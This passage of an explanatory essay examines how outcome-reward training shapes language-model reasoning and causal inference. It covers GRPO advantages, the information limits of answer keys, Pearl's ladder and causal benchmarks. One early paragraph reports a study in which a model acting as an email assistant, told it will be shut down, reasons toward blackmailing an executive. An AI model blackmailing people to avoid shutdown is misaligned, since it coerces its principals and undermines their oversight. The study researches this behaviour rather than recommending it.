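If the editor keeps the later text in place, the model may not need to recover from the edit. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing or altering one step rarely mattered, because the model could usually get the answer from other steps. In the addition example, deleting the first partial sum would have little effect on the answer if the later ones were still there.

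Resampling gives another result. If we delete the first partial sum and let the model continue, it will write the same sum again. Its chance of success is therefore the same before and after that step, so the step has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give a similar example with a logical expression, where evaluating one part is necessary but has no advantage because the model would always do it. Their measure shows how much a step changed this model's expected chance of success, not whether the model could have succeeded without it.

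Du and colleagues also found that, with the reasoning mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were more likely than not to succeed at every step rose from 24% to 61%. The probability of success at the first step takes into account all the reasoning the model is going to write. It can be high because the model could answer without that reasoning, or because the reasoning reliably leads to the answer. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, which may not be true in the second case.

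Resampling has an advantage over handwritten edits for testing what a certain kind of thought does. Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into reasoning that had led to blackmail. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. These sentences often didn't fit the preceding text, and the model ignored or overrode them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated from the same preceding text had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely.

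A model can restate an idea after it is removed, so they also resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after only a few attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect on it. A single deletion would have understated that effect, because the model could have written the plan again a few lines later.

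Outcome-reward training compares outputs sampled from the model, so it is closer to resampling the reasoning than to cutting or editing it. If all 16 outputs for a question contain the same correct partial sum, the differences in their rewards don't show what that sum contributed.

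## What does rewarding the final answer teach about cause and effect?

Outcome-reward training estimates a causal effect, much as a medical trial does. The effect is how much writing one trace (a chain of thought and its final answer) rather than another changes the chance of passing the check. Whether the model also learns anything about the subject of the questions, such as drugs or storms, depends on where the answer key came from.

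### Why the training resembles a randomised trial

Policy-gradient methods change the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For a question q, the average reward is

J = Σ p(c | q) × P(R = 1 | do(c), q),

where the sum runs over every trace c the model could write. Changing the weights changes how often the model writes each trace, which is the first factor. It doesn't change the second factor, because the answer key alone determines whether a given answer passes. The gradient of J is therefore

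∇J = Σ p(c | q) × R(c) × ∇ log p(c | q),

where R(c) is 1 if the trace passes and 0 if it fails, and ∇ log p(c | q) is the direction in which to move the weights to make c more likely. Nobody could add up every possible trace. But the formula is an average over traces drawn with the model's own probabilities, so the training program can estimate it from a sample.

Researchers running a randomized trial also know the probability with which they assigned each treatment. If only one patient in ten got the drug, they can correct for this by counting each of those patients ten times. Training makes the same correction by using the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of a trace. This gradient is the gradient of p divided by p, so a rare trace counts for more each time it appears.

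Take the earlier choice between "substitution", which the model writes 30% of the time and which succeeds 60% of the time, and "factoring", which succeeds 40% of the time. For a choice between two tokens, the average push on the network's score for one of them is

p × (1 − p) × (success rate with it − success rate with the other).

For "substitution" this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.042, and for "factoring" it is −0.042. Training therefore makes substitution more common.

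The formula also deals with confounding by the prefix, because it compares only continuations of the same prefix. In the earlier example, checking looked harmful because the model mostly checked its work after a slip, so imitating whatever is most common in successful attempts would discourage checking. After a slip, however, checking raises the success rate from 30% to 40%. The model checks its work 80% of the time in that situation, so the average push towards checking is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = +0.016.

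This is a sound estimate of a causal effect, but the effect is narrow. If the answer key is wrong, the training program will correctly estimate which traces lead to the wrong answer.

### One update with eight traces

The group comparison DeepSeek used goes by the name of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In the version that Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, the model writes eight traces for each question. The advantage of trace i is

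Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group.

Suppose two of the eight traces are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right trace gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one trace were right, it would get +2.65 and the others would each get −0.38, so a right trace is reinforced more strongly when right traces are rare.

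Every token in a trace gets the trace's advantage. If a trace with a correct final answer contains a mistake at token 200 and a correction at token 600, both get +1.73. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this among the method's basic limitations, because no individual step gets direct credit or blame.

The failed traces partly correct for this. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that GRPO doesn't identify which action caused a success, but it does make actions less likely when they are more common in failures than in successes on the same question. Suppose an invalid step appears in one of the two right traces and five of the six wrong ones. Each right trace has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the step's advantages add up to 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, and the update discourages it on balance.

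The researchers compared GRPO with a method that discards the model's failed attempts and trains it to imitate the successful ones. Like a trial that follows only the patients who recovered, this method has no failures to compare with the successes. The model improved faster at first than it did with GRPO, but then levelled off. It also produced many more invalid steps, because it learned to copy everything in a successful trace, whether or not it helped produce the answer.

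### How much a single score can convey

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and it carries less when the result is easy to guess in advance. If a trace passes with probability p, the entropy of its score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The table gives this figure and the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure. When all eight scores are the same, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

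| Success rate per trace | Bits per score, at most | Groups of eight with mixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, used this to speed up training. When a model nearly always failed at a task, they restarted it partway through one of its successful attempts, and when it nearly always succeeded, they restarted it partway through a failed one. Both kinds of restart moved the success rate closer to 50%. On a set of software-repair tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in about half the time.

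Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much information rewards supply over a whole training run. The policy-gradient update is a direction multiplied by an advantage. The direction depends on the trace and the current weights, so only the advantage depends on what the checker rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 5.3 million outputs in training. If each reward supplied one bit, the total would be less than a megabyte, whereas pretraining supplies roughly one bit per token.

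Thinking Machines, an AI company, also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 traces each, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The model learned just as well when training could adjust only a small add-on of 3 million parameters. This result fits the estimate but doesn't test it strictly, because the add-on could store far more than 320,000 bits.

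The few bits a model gets from a reward for its final answer can teach it a lot because they all concern the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining, where the model gets far more information, but most of it is about predicting words, and the model learns the task only incidentally.

However, entropy is only an upper limit on the information in a score, so an unpredictable score can still be uninformative. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a person who compares two answers without paying attention. The person's choices may split evenly, which gives the maximum entropy of one bit, but carry no information about which answer is better. A reward can likewise carry no information about the world, even if the checker always compares answers with the key correctly.

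### What the reward can teach about the world

Let W be the facts a question is about, such as whether a drug works, and let K be the answer key. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches K, so K is the only input to the reward from outside the model.

The first traces depend only on the starting weights, the prompt and the sampler's noise. K determines their rewards, and each update to the weights uses only the traces and their rewards. So W can affect the traces or the rewards only through K.

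A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that processing a message cannot add information about its subject. So

I(W; traces and rewards | q, θ₀) ≤ I(W; K | q, θ₀),

where I is mutual information, q is the prompt and θ₀ is the starting weights. Training on a prompt can convey no more about the world than its answer key does. The starting weights may already contain a good deal about W from pretraining, and the limit applies to what the rewards add to that. For training on many questions, K is the whole list of keys.

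Sampling more traces doesn't remove this limit. A "yes" or "no" answer key contains at most one bit, however many traces the model writes.

In the two imaginary worlds from the causal hierarchy theorem, the hospital records are identical, but the treatment does nothing in the first world and helps in the second. The records show that treated and untreated patients did equally well. If someone uses them to answer the question "Does this treatment help patients recover?", the answer key is "no" in both worlds, which is wrong in the second.

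A trace that ends in "no" gets a reward of 1 and a trace that ends in "yes" gets 0, whether or not the drug works. If the drug was equally likely to work or not, finding out whether it works would provide one bit of information, and the answer key provides none of it. The rewards can still vary from trace to trace, and the model's score can still climb to 100%, but if the drug works, the model will have learned to give the wrong answer every time.

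If somebody runs a large randomised trial before writing the answer key, the key will be "no" in the first world and "yes" in the second. The reward can then convey the full bit of information that distinguishes the two worlds. But the people who ran the trial did the intervening, and the model learns the result as a student learns from a marked exam.

In practice, models may not even learn the facts that an answer key contains. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested this with factual questions. Models trained with rewards gave correct answers much more readily than they had before training, but the gap narrowed on every set of questions when each model had up to 256 attempts. The training had mostly made it easier for models to recall facts they already had. This is expected, since a model can be rewarded for a fact only after producing it.

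### Mathematics and code

Answer keys in mathematics follow from definitions, so they avoid the problem with the drug question. If the key to an arithmetic problem is wrong, anyone can find the mistake by reworking the problem, without observing anything. In the strict sense of information theory, the key adds nothing to the question, because a reader with unlimited computing power could derive the key from the question. A real model has limited computing power, so it benefits from being told which of its attempts were right. This training makes it better at deriving answers from information it already has.

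*Deep Reinforcement Learning* groups exact answer checkers with compilers, unit tests and proof checkers, but unlike an answer checker, a unit test runs the program the model wrote. Suppose the training text describes an old version of a software library, and the new version returns its results in a different order. A model that relies on the old description will write programs that fail, and training will make it less likely to write them. This can happen without anyone knowing about the change, provided the tests specify what the finished program should do.

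For code, then, K has to include whatever happens when the computer runs the program. The reward can therefore contain some information about the world that nobody had written down, though only about the software on one machine.

### Pearl's "level one and three-fourths"

In a 2023 interview, Mackenzie asked Pearl whether reinforcement learning could bring a machine to the second level of the ladder of causation by giving it data on interventions. Pearl agreed, and put it at "level one and three-fourths". He gave the example of a chess program, which can conclude after many games that one move gives it a better chance of checkmate than another.

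He held back the last quarter because the program can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, and can't combine what it knows about doing A and doing B to predict what would happen if it did both. He said it would need a causal model for either.

The first part of this describes outcome-reward training well if we replace chess moves with reasoning traces. Researchers have since run experiments that bear on both of his reservations, though most were studying other questions.

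### Moves the model hasn't tried

Pearl's point about untried moves seems to follow from the policy-gradient formula, since a trace that never appears in the sample contributes nothing to the estimate. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) show in *F-GRPO* that when training reinforces the right answers in a sampled group, the probability of right answers outside the group can even fall, because probabilities must add up to one.

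They also give a formula for how often this risk arises. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and one-tenth of its right answers use an unusual method. With groups of eight, about 66% of groups will change the weights without containing the unusual method. The figure is 45% with groups of two, because many of those groups have no effect, and 19% with groups of 32. Of these three sizes, the risk is highest for the medium-sized groups that are practical for developers. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" can open a new line of reasoning, and Huang and colleagues found that training also tended to eliminate these words where they had been possible but unlikely.

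Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) directly tested untried actions in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, training small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In one kind of puzzle, 5% of chests have a changed lock that only a hammer can open. On the other chests, the key works 80% of the time. One failure with the key raises the probability of a changed lock to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%, which makes the hammer more likely to work than the key.

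The games in the training text came from a player who chose actions in proportion to these probabilities, and the models learned to do the same. They chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% of the time after two. Rewarding the models for winning made them more decisive, changing these rates to 10% and 77%.

When the researchers made the hammer rare in the training text, the result depended on luck. If it appeared at most once in every 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned to use it, and training made it rarer still. At higher frequencies, a run tended to learn the switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. The chance of learning depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had an even chance with about 35 such groups and a nine in ten chance with 80.

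The evidence so far supports Pearl, but one of the successful runs shows that his first reservation is wrong as a claim about individual actions. In that run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles during the reward training, yet its probability of switching tools on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to try the other tool after the usual one fails, whatever the obstacle.

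The researchers had built all nine obstacles to work the same way, so extending the rule to an untried obstacle was correct. If the untried tool had been useless on that obstacle, the rewards and the 93-point rise would have been the same. The model generalised from the other obstacles, and nothing in its training could have shown whether this was safe. A causal model of the puzzle would at least have included the assumption that the obstacles were alike.

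### Doing A and B together

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters. One might reverse a string and another might double every letter. They then rewarded it for correctly applying two functions in a row. It learned to do this with pairs it had never seen combined, and with more than two functions. It could also combine skills in a different task if it already knew the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

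What a model is rewarded for greatly affects what it learns. In their post on the work, Yuan and colleagues report that a model rewarded only for single functions became very good at them but still failed to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks, by contrast, also improves the separate skills.

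Training on short combinations of problems helps models solve longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on mathematics problems joined in pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. The new skill can be uneven across types of problem. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to produce kinds of expression they hadn't seen in training, but remained weak on some shapes of expression however long the training went on.

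Some experiments contradict Yuan and colleagues. In *Select and Improve* (2026), rewarding a model on chained problems brought no improvement unless it had already imitated a few examples of chaining, even though it had all the separate skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a likely explanation. Models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training, so they never got a reward. A modest number of worked combinations was enough for them to start improving. The experiments may disagree because only some of the starting models produced complete solutions by chance.

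Pearl's second reservation therefore holds for a model rewarded for A and B separately, but not for one rewarded for a range of combinations. However, combining is easier in all of these tasks than in Pearl's case, because anyone who knows what f and g do can work out f(g(x)). Two drugs might each be harmless alone but dangerous together, and perfect knowledge of the two separate trials wouldn't reveal this. A model that has learned to combine string functions has become better at derivation, which wouldn't help it here because the drugs' combined effect can't be derived from those trials.

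### Does the training create new abilities?

If rewards can only strengthen what the model already produces, then perhaps the model never learns to do anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and researchers have disputed it since.

Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with rewards did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because the base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school-level arithmetic. Yue and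 colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

Other researchers have found that part of the apparent gain comes from how people measure it. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that several well-known improvements shrank or disappeared when the base and trained models got the same number of attempts and the test questions weren't already in the training data. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the gains of 20 published models into three parts. When the length limit was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished before reaching it. When the limit was generous, the trained models were more often right on problems the base model could also solve. Problems that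 only the trained model could solve added a net gain of at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that seemed to be of this kind and confirmed only 3.5% of them.

All 20 of those models started from ones that had already learned to write long reasoning, so rewards had less to add. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that the starting point matters. Rewards applied directly to a partly pretrained model increased the share of problems it could solve in 32 attempts, but when the model had first imitated worked solutions, rewards only made it more consistent.

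The best evidence for new abilities comes from cases where the base model fails even after many attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model to simplify strings one rule at a time, then gave it problems that were too long to solve that way within the length limit. The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training that rewarded only the final answer, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

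Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could see how the model did this. It first got better at single steps. Later it began to merge steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a" where the rules required an intermediate "bc", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. By about the 12,500th round of training, merged steps had become more common than single ones. The pretraining text contained no merged steps, but each was close enough to something the model already did that it was likely enough to turn up in a sample and earn a reward.

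Results on practical tasks support the same conclusion, some more strongly than others. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems after the reward training and 85.7% before it. It solved 33 problems only after the training and one only before it. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16. This is weaker evidence, because the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up.

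Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) took a more causal approach in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, intervening on individual tokens. They had a base model write, but replaced its most probable next token with the reward-trained version's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model alone solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, the trained model 19.3%, and the mixture 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone produced about a third of the gain.

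Inserting the base model's own most likely choice at those positions reached only 14.7%, even with "Alright" at the start. It should have worked about as well as inserting the trained model's choice if training had only made the base model's likely choices more likely. So the trained model had learned to make some choices the base model wouldn't usually make, while the base model could already write nearly everything in between. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

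Qu argues that whether rewards create abilities depends on what the base model can already do. If the model often produces complete solutions, rewards make them more common. If it has the parts of a solution but rarely puts them together, rewards can produce something new, provided the model sometimes succeeds. If it lacks the parts, it needs other training first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that problems a model never solves don't help it, but a well-chosen sequence of problems can extend what it can solve.

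What rewards can teach also depends on the amount of training. No run had learned to use the rare hammer with the original amount. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the models four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to use it, almost exactly the number their formula predicted.

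## Can thinking take the place of an experiment?

Outcome rewards can't give a model more information about the world than the answer key contains, but the model may already contain more information than it can readily use. If so, it could reach new causal conclusions by reasoning, without new data.

People sometimes learn about causes by thinking instead of experimenting. Galileo's argument about falling bodies is a famous case. Suppose heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and someone ties a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone would alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. The pair can't do both, so thinking alone shows that something is wrong with the idea that heavier stones fall faster.

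### Making knowledge usable

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) that learning by thinking looks paradoxical, because the thinker gets no new information yet ends up knowing something new. She finds it in explanation, simulation, analogy and reasoning. Students who explain worked examples to themselves do better on later problems, especially those that go beyond the examples. We can find out which way the last of three interlocking gears turns by picturing them in motion. Darwin drew conclusions about natural selection by comparing it with selective breeding. And a driver may know that today is Wednesday and that one car park is best avoided on Wednesdays, but still head for it until she puts the two facts together.

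Lombrozo's solution is that a mind can hold information in a form that doesn't suit the task. For example, 38 is easier to recognize as an even number than XXXVIII. Rewriting the numeral adds no information, but it makes some of what was already there easier to use. Explaining and simulating can do the same for knowledge that a person has only as a habit or an intuition.

Her example from a language model is GPT-4's answer to whether 420 is 60% of 700. It first answered no, then wrote out 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrected itself. GPT-4 could already multiply, but the product had to be in the prefix before it could use it in the rest of the answer.

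Lombrozo also describes a child who checks inside a shoe before putting it on, having seen a parent do so. When someone asks why, the child suggests spiders. If the parent really does check for spiders, the child has worked out something true about the world from a copied habit. Language models copy far more from people than a child does, so explaining what they have copied might reveal causes that nobody has stated. But the parent might be checking for pebbles, and the child can't rule this out just by thinking.

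Lombrozo accepts that thinking can lead to false conclusions, but she expects it to be somewhat reliable because evolution, experience or deliberate design has shaped how minds think. She also argues that a learner with unlimited time and memory could draw every conclusion as soon as it had the premises, so it would not need to think later. This is close to Hanna and Corrado's result that an optimal policy never thinks.

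### Joining facts that never appeared together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces the benefit of thinking in language models to the way text groups facts. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages describe the climate of France's capital in those words. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from the page on Paris.

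The same works for probabilities. Suppose that half of all people exercise, half sleep well and half are in a good mood. One survey finds that 90% of people who exercise sleep well, and only 10% of those who don't. Another finds that 80% of people who sleep well are in a good mood, and 20% of those who don't. If exercise tells us nothing more about mood once we know how someone slept, then

P(good mood | exercise) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

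although neither survey asked about both exercise and mood.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that such steps reduce error for a learner that has seen only neighbouring pairs in a row of variables. Their learner's training pulls every probability towards an even split. If it pulls them halfway, 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.8 becomes 0.65. Going through sleep then gives 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.56. Answering directly gives 0.5, because the learner has never seen exercise and mood together. Both are well below the correct answer of 0.74, but 0.56 is closer.

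They also tested this on small transformers. They built ten networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and trained a transformer on a million samples from each. Each sample contained one variable and some of its neighbours in the network. In each network, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample. The researchers then had each transformer estimate the probability of one variable in a pair given the other, either immediately or after writing values for other variables it chose.

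Writing the other variables first made the estimates much more accurate, but it helped little when each training sample contained nearly all the variables or grouped variables that had little influence on one another. In the second case, the model had no reliable steps to join together. With the right grouping, 70% of the traces included enough variables to account for all the influence between the two in question, compared with 34% with the wrong grouping.

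Reasoning also reduced the amount of training data needed. The model that had seen only neighbourhoods became very accurate with reasoning after about 120 million training tokens. A model that saw nearly all the variables together, including the 25 pairs, needed over three times as much training to do as well without reasoning.

All of these probabilities are of the seeing kind. The surveys imply that 74% of people who exercise are in a good mood, but they don't show what percentage would be in a good mood if everyone exercised.

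### Working out what a known causal model implies

A model can work out the effect of an intervention from observational data by reasoning alone if it is told what causes what. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, tested how well language models do this and whether training with rewards improves them. Each question gave ten yes-or-no variables, their probabilities and all the causal arrows between them, then asked for another probability at one of Pearl's three levels: association, intervention or counterfactual.

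Lu and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 questions for each level. Some copies wrote out their reasoning and were rewarded mainly for correct answers. Others learned through supervised training to give the correct answer immediately. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the true probability. The figures below exclude questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference.

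| Level and model size (parameters) | With reasoning, before training | With reasoning, after reward training | Without reasoning, after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, 3 billion | 16% | 50% | 56% |
| Intervention, 7 billion | 51% | 90% | 58% |
| Intervention, 32 billion | 89% | 97% | 70% |
| Association, 3 billion | 7% | 26% | 36% |
| Association, 7 billion | 19% | 57% | 40% |
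| Association, 32 billion | 59% | 78% | 48% |
| Counterfactual, 3 billion | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Counterfactual, 7 billion | 7% | 14% | 15% |
| Counterfactual, 32 billion | 11% | 16% | 18% |

The two larger models did much better with reasoning and rewards on the first two levels. Even before training, the largest model did better with reasoning than its supervised copy did without it.

The language models did better on questions about interventions than on questions about observations, although Pearl's ladder places intervention higher. Once we know the causal model, we can answer an intervention question by fixing one variable and calculating forwards from causes to effects. After an observation, we usually also have to calculate backwards from an effect to its likely causes. The ladder ranks questions by the knowledge they require, and Lu and colleagues note that their questions supply all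 of that knowledge.

This also explains why training on one level helped on another. The 7-billion-parameter model rewarded only for association questions went from 51% to 88% on intervention questions, almost as high as the copy trained on them. It had become better at calculating with causal models, which both levels require.

Lu and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for faulty derivations, including cases where a model treated an intervention as an observation. On a small set of traces, one of the researchers agreed with o4-mini's verdict in 25 of 30 cases. In a sample of 80 intervention questions, the share of traces with faulty derivations fell from 40% to 16% for the 7-billion-parameter model. So a reward for the final answer can improve a model's reasoning about interventions if the question describes the causes.

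After training with rewards, the smallest model mostly stopped writing out its calculations. On intervention questions, 80% of its traces contained no explicit summing over the other variables, compared with 36% before training. Its calculations had rarely been right, so it could guess without losing much accuracy. Yu and colleagues' models similarly stopped reasoning through some puzzles.

The rewarded models differed from the supervised ones both in how they were trained and in writing out their reasoning. Lu and colleagues partly separated these effects by training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate its own successful reasoning traces. It then got 76% of intervention questions right, compared with 58% for the supervised copy and 90% for the rewarded one. On association questions it got only 40%, the same as the supervised copy. So the rewards did more than get the model to write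 its reasoning.

No kind of training helped much with counterfactual questions, which require a model to infer the background conditions of the observed case and then recalculate that case with one variable changed. The researchers found no trace in which a model attempted the standard method, and explaining it in the prompt didn't raise accuracy. But on counterfactual problems with three or four variables and no randomness in the mechanisms, the largest model was right 99% of the time before any reward training. It seems to have failed on the harder questions mainly because of the amount of calculation they required.

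### Finding causes in correlations

We usually aren't given the causal model, but correlations alone can sometimes reveal part of it. Suppose an alarm goes off if there is smoke or steam, and smoke and steam occur independently. Each correlates with the alarm but not with the other. But if the alarm has gone off and there is no smoke, there must be steam. If the alarm caused both, or if one affected the other through the alarm, smoke and steam would correlate overall. So we can conclude without an experiment that the causal arrows point towards the alarm.

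Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested whether reasoning models can draw causal conclusions from correlations and independences. They used Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which a model reads the correlations and independences among a few lettered variables and judges whether a causal claim follows. Scores are F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the valid claims and accepts few invalid ones. Random guessing scores 20, and GPT-4 scored 29 in the benchmark's original tests. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65 when the prompt listed the steps of a standard method. With a separate prompt for each of the four steps, the two models scored 84 and 80.

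The researchers supplied the method, so these scores don't show that the models would have produced it on their own. But the models weren't trained on the benchmark, and the prompt didn't contain the answers.

The method also relies on assumptions that the correlations can't confirm. One is that variables never look independent by coincidence. A drug that raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it equally by another would break this assumption, because it would seem unrelated to blood pressure.

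Even with these assumptions, several causal graphs often fit the same correlations. Corr2Cause counts a claim as valid only if it holds in all of them. A perfect score would mean that a model drew every conclusion the correlations support and no others.

### One set of records, two causal models

The survey of exercise, sleep and mood gives an example of what lies beyond that limit. Let A be exercise, B good sleep and C a good mood, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. Each is 1 for half of the people. A matches B in 90% of people, and C matches B in 80%.

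One causal model is a chain, A → B → C, in which exercise (A) improves sleep (B) and sleep improves mood (C). The other is a fork, A ← B → C, in which good sleep gives people the energy to exercise and puts them in a good mood, so sleep is a confounder. The models' predictions differ only when somebody intervenes. Without an intervention, both predict that out of 1,000 people, 360 will exercise, sleep well and be in a good mood, and 90 will exercise and sleep well but be in a bad mood. They also agree on the other six combinations.

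| | Chain, A → B → C | Fork, A ← B → C |
|---|---|---|
| P(C=1 \| A=1), seeing | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| P(C=1 \| do(A=1)), doing | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| P(C=1 \| do(B=1)), doing | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the chain, if everyone took up exercise, 74% of people would be in a good mood, because exercise would improve their sleep. In the fork, exercise would not affect sleep, and the share of people in a good mood would stay at half.

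This is a small case of what the causal hierarchy theorem guarantees, and Bayes' rule shows why more thought about the survey can't help:

odds after = odds before × P(records | chain) ÷ P(records | fork).

The two probabilities are always equal, so the last two terms cancel. A reasoner who starts with even odds should still have even odds after a million records or a million tokens of reasoning.

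The records do settle some questions about doing. If the chain and the fork are the only possibilities, then getting everyone to sleep well would put 80% of people in a good mood, whichever is true. (A third model, in which mood affects sleep and sleep affects exercise, would also fit the records. If we can't exclude it, even this answer is uncertain.)

Outside knowledge can rule out one of the causal models. If the survey recorded exercise in the afternoon and sleep the following night, that night's sleep can't have caused the exercise. A language model may also have read about trials in which researchers assigned people to exercise. It could then answer correctly by thinking, but only because those researchers had already done the experiment.

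Otherwise, someone has to run an experiment. Suppose we get 50 randomly chosen people to exercise, and 37 of them are in a good mood. Each good mood multiplies the odds in favor of the chain by 0.74 ÷ 0.50 = 1.48, and each bad mood multiplies them by 0.26 ÷ 0.50 = 0.52. Together, the 50 results move the odds from even to about 400 to 1.

### Asking a language model for the result

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, try to get past this limit without running the experiment. Their program has a language model propose several causal graphs that might fit a list of correlations. The program then picks a question to which the graphs imply different answers, such as whether C would change if someone set A, and prompts the same model with it. It raises the probability of the graphs consistent with the model's answer, lowers that of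 the others, and repeats the process with another question. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

They motivate this with a theorem about why training on examples fails. It applies to a learner that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. If two candidate answers to a problem have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, the learner's scores for them can differ by no more than

Bκ√(2δ),

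where B limits the size of the learned weights and κ the size of the internal representations. If B and κ are both 1, the largest possible difference is 0.2 when δ is 0.02, but only 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that larger graphs make right and wrong answers ever more alike in this sense, until the learner can't separate them.

A neural network behaves like such a learner when training barely changes its internal representations. In that case, the theorem covers supervised training, training on preferences between answers, and learning from examples in the prompt. It doesn't cover outcome-reward training or, as Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge, networks that learn new representations. So the title's claim about why language models fail goes further than the proof.

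Their main illustration is also a chain and a fork. The text describes the two as giving identical correlations but not being equivalent, while the diagram labels them observationally equivalent. The diagram is right, because in both graphs the outer variables correlate but become independent once we know the middle one.

This undermines the method in the case it was meant for. Roy and Parbhoo assume that the language model answers questions about imagined interventions correctly more than half the time. Suppose the chain is true in half of the problems and the fork in the other half. The list of correlations is the same in both, so the model says that C would change with the same probability s. It is right with probability s when the chain is true and 1 − s when the fork is true. On average it is right

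½s + ½(1 − s) = ½

of the time, whatever s is. To do better it needs some other knowledge, such as what it has read about exercise and sleep. If the variables are just called A, B and C, it has none.

The program would still assign a high probability to the chain. It assumes an error rate of 10%, so each "yes" multiplies the odds in favor of the chain by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and two raise even odds to 81 to 1. If the model always outputs "yes", the program reaches the same odds for the chain even when the fork is true.

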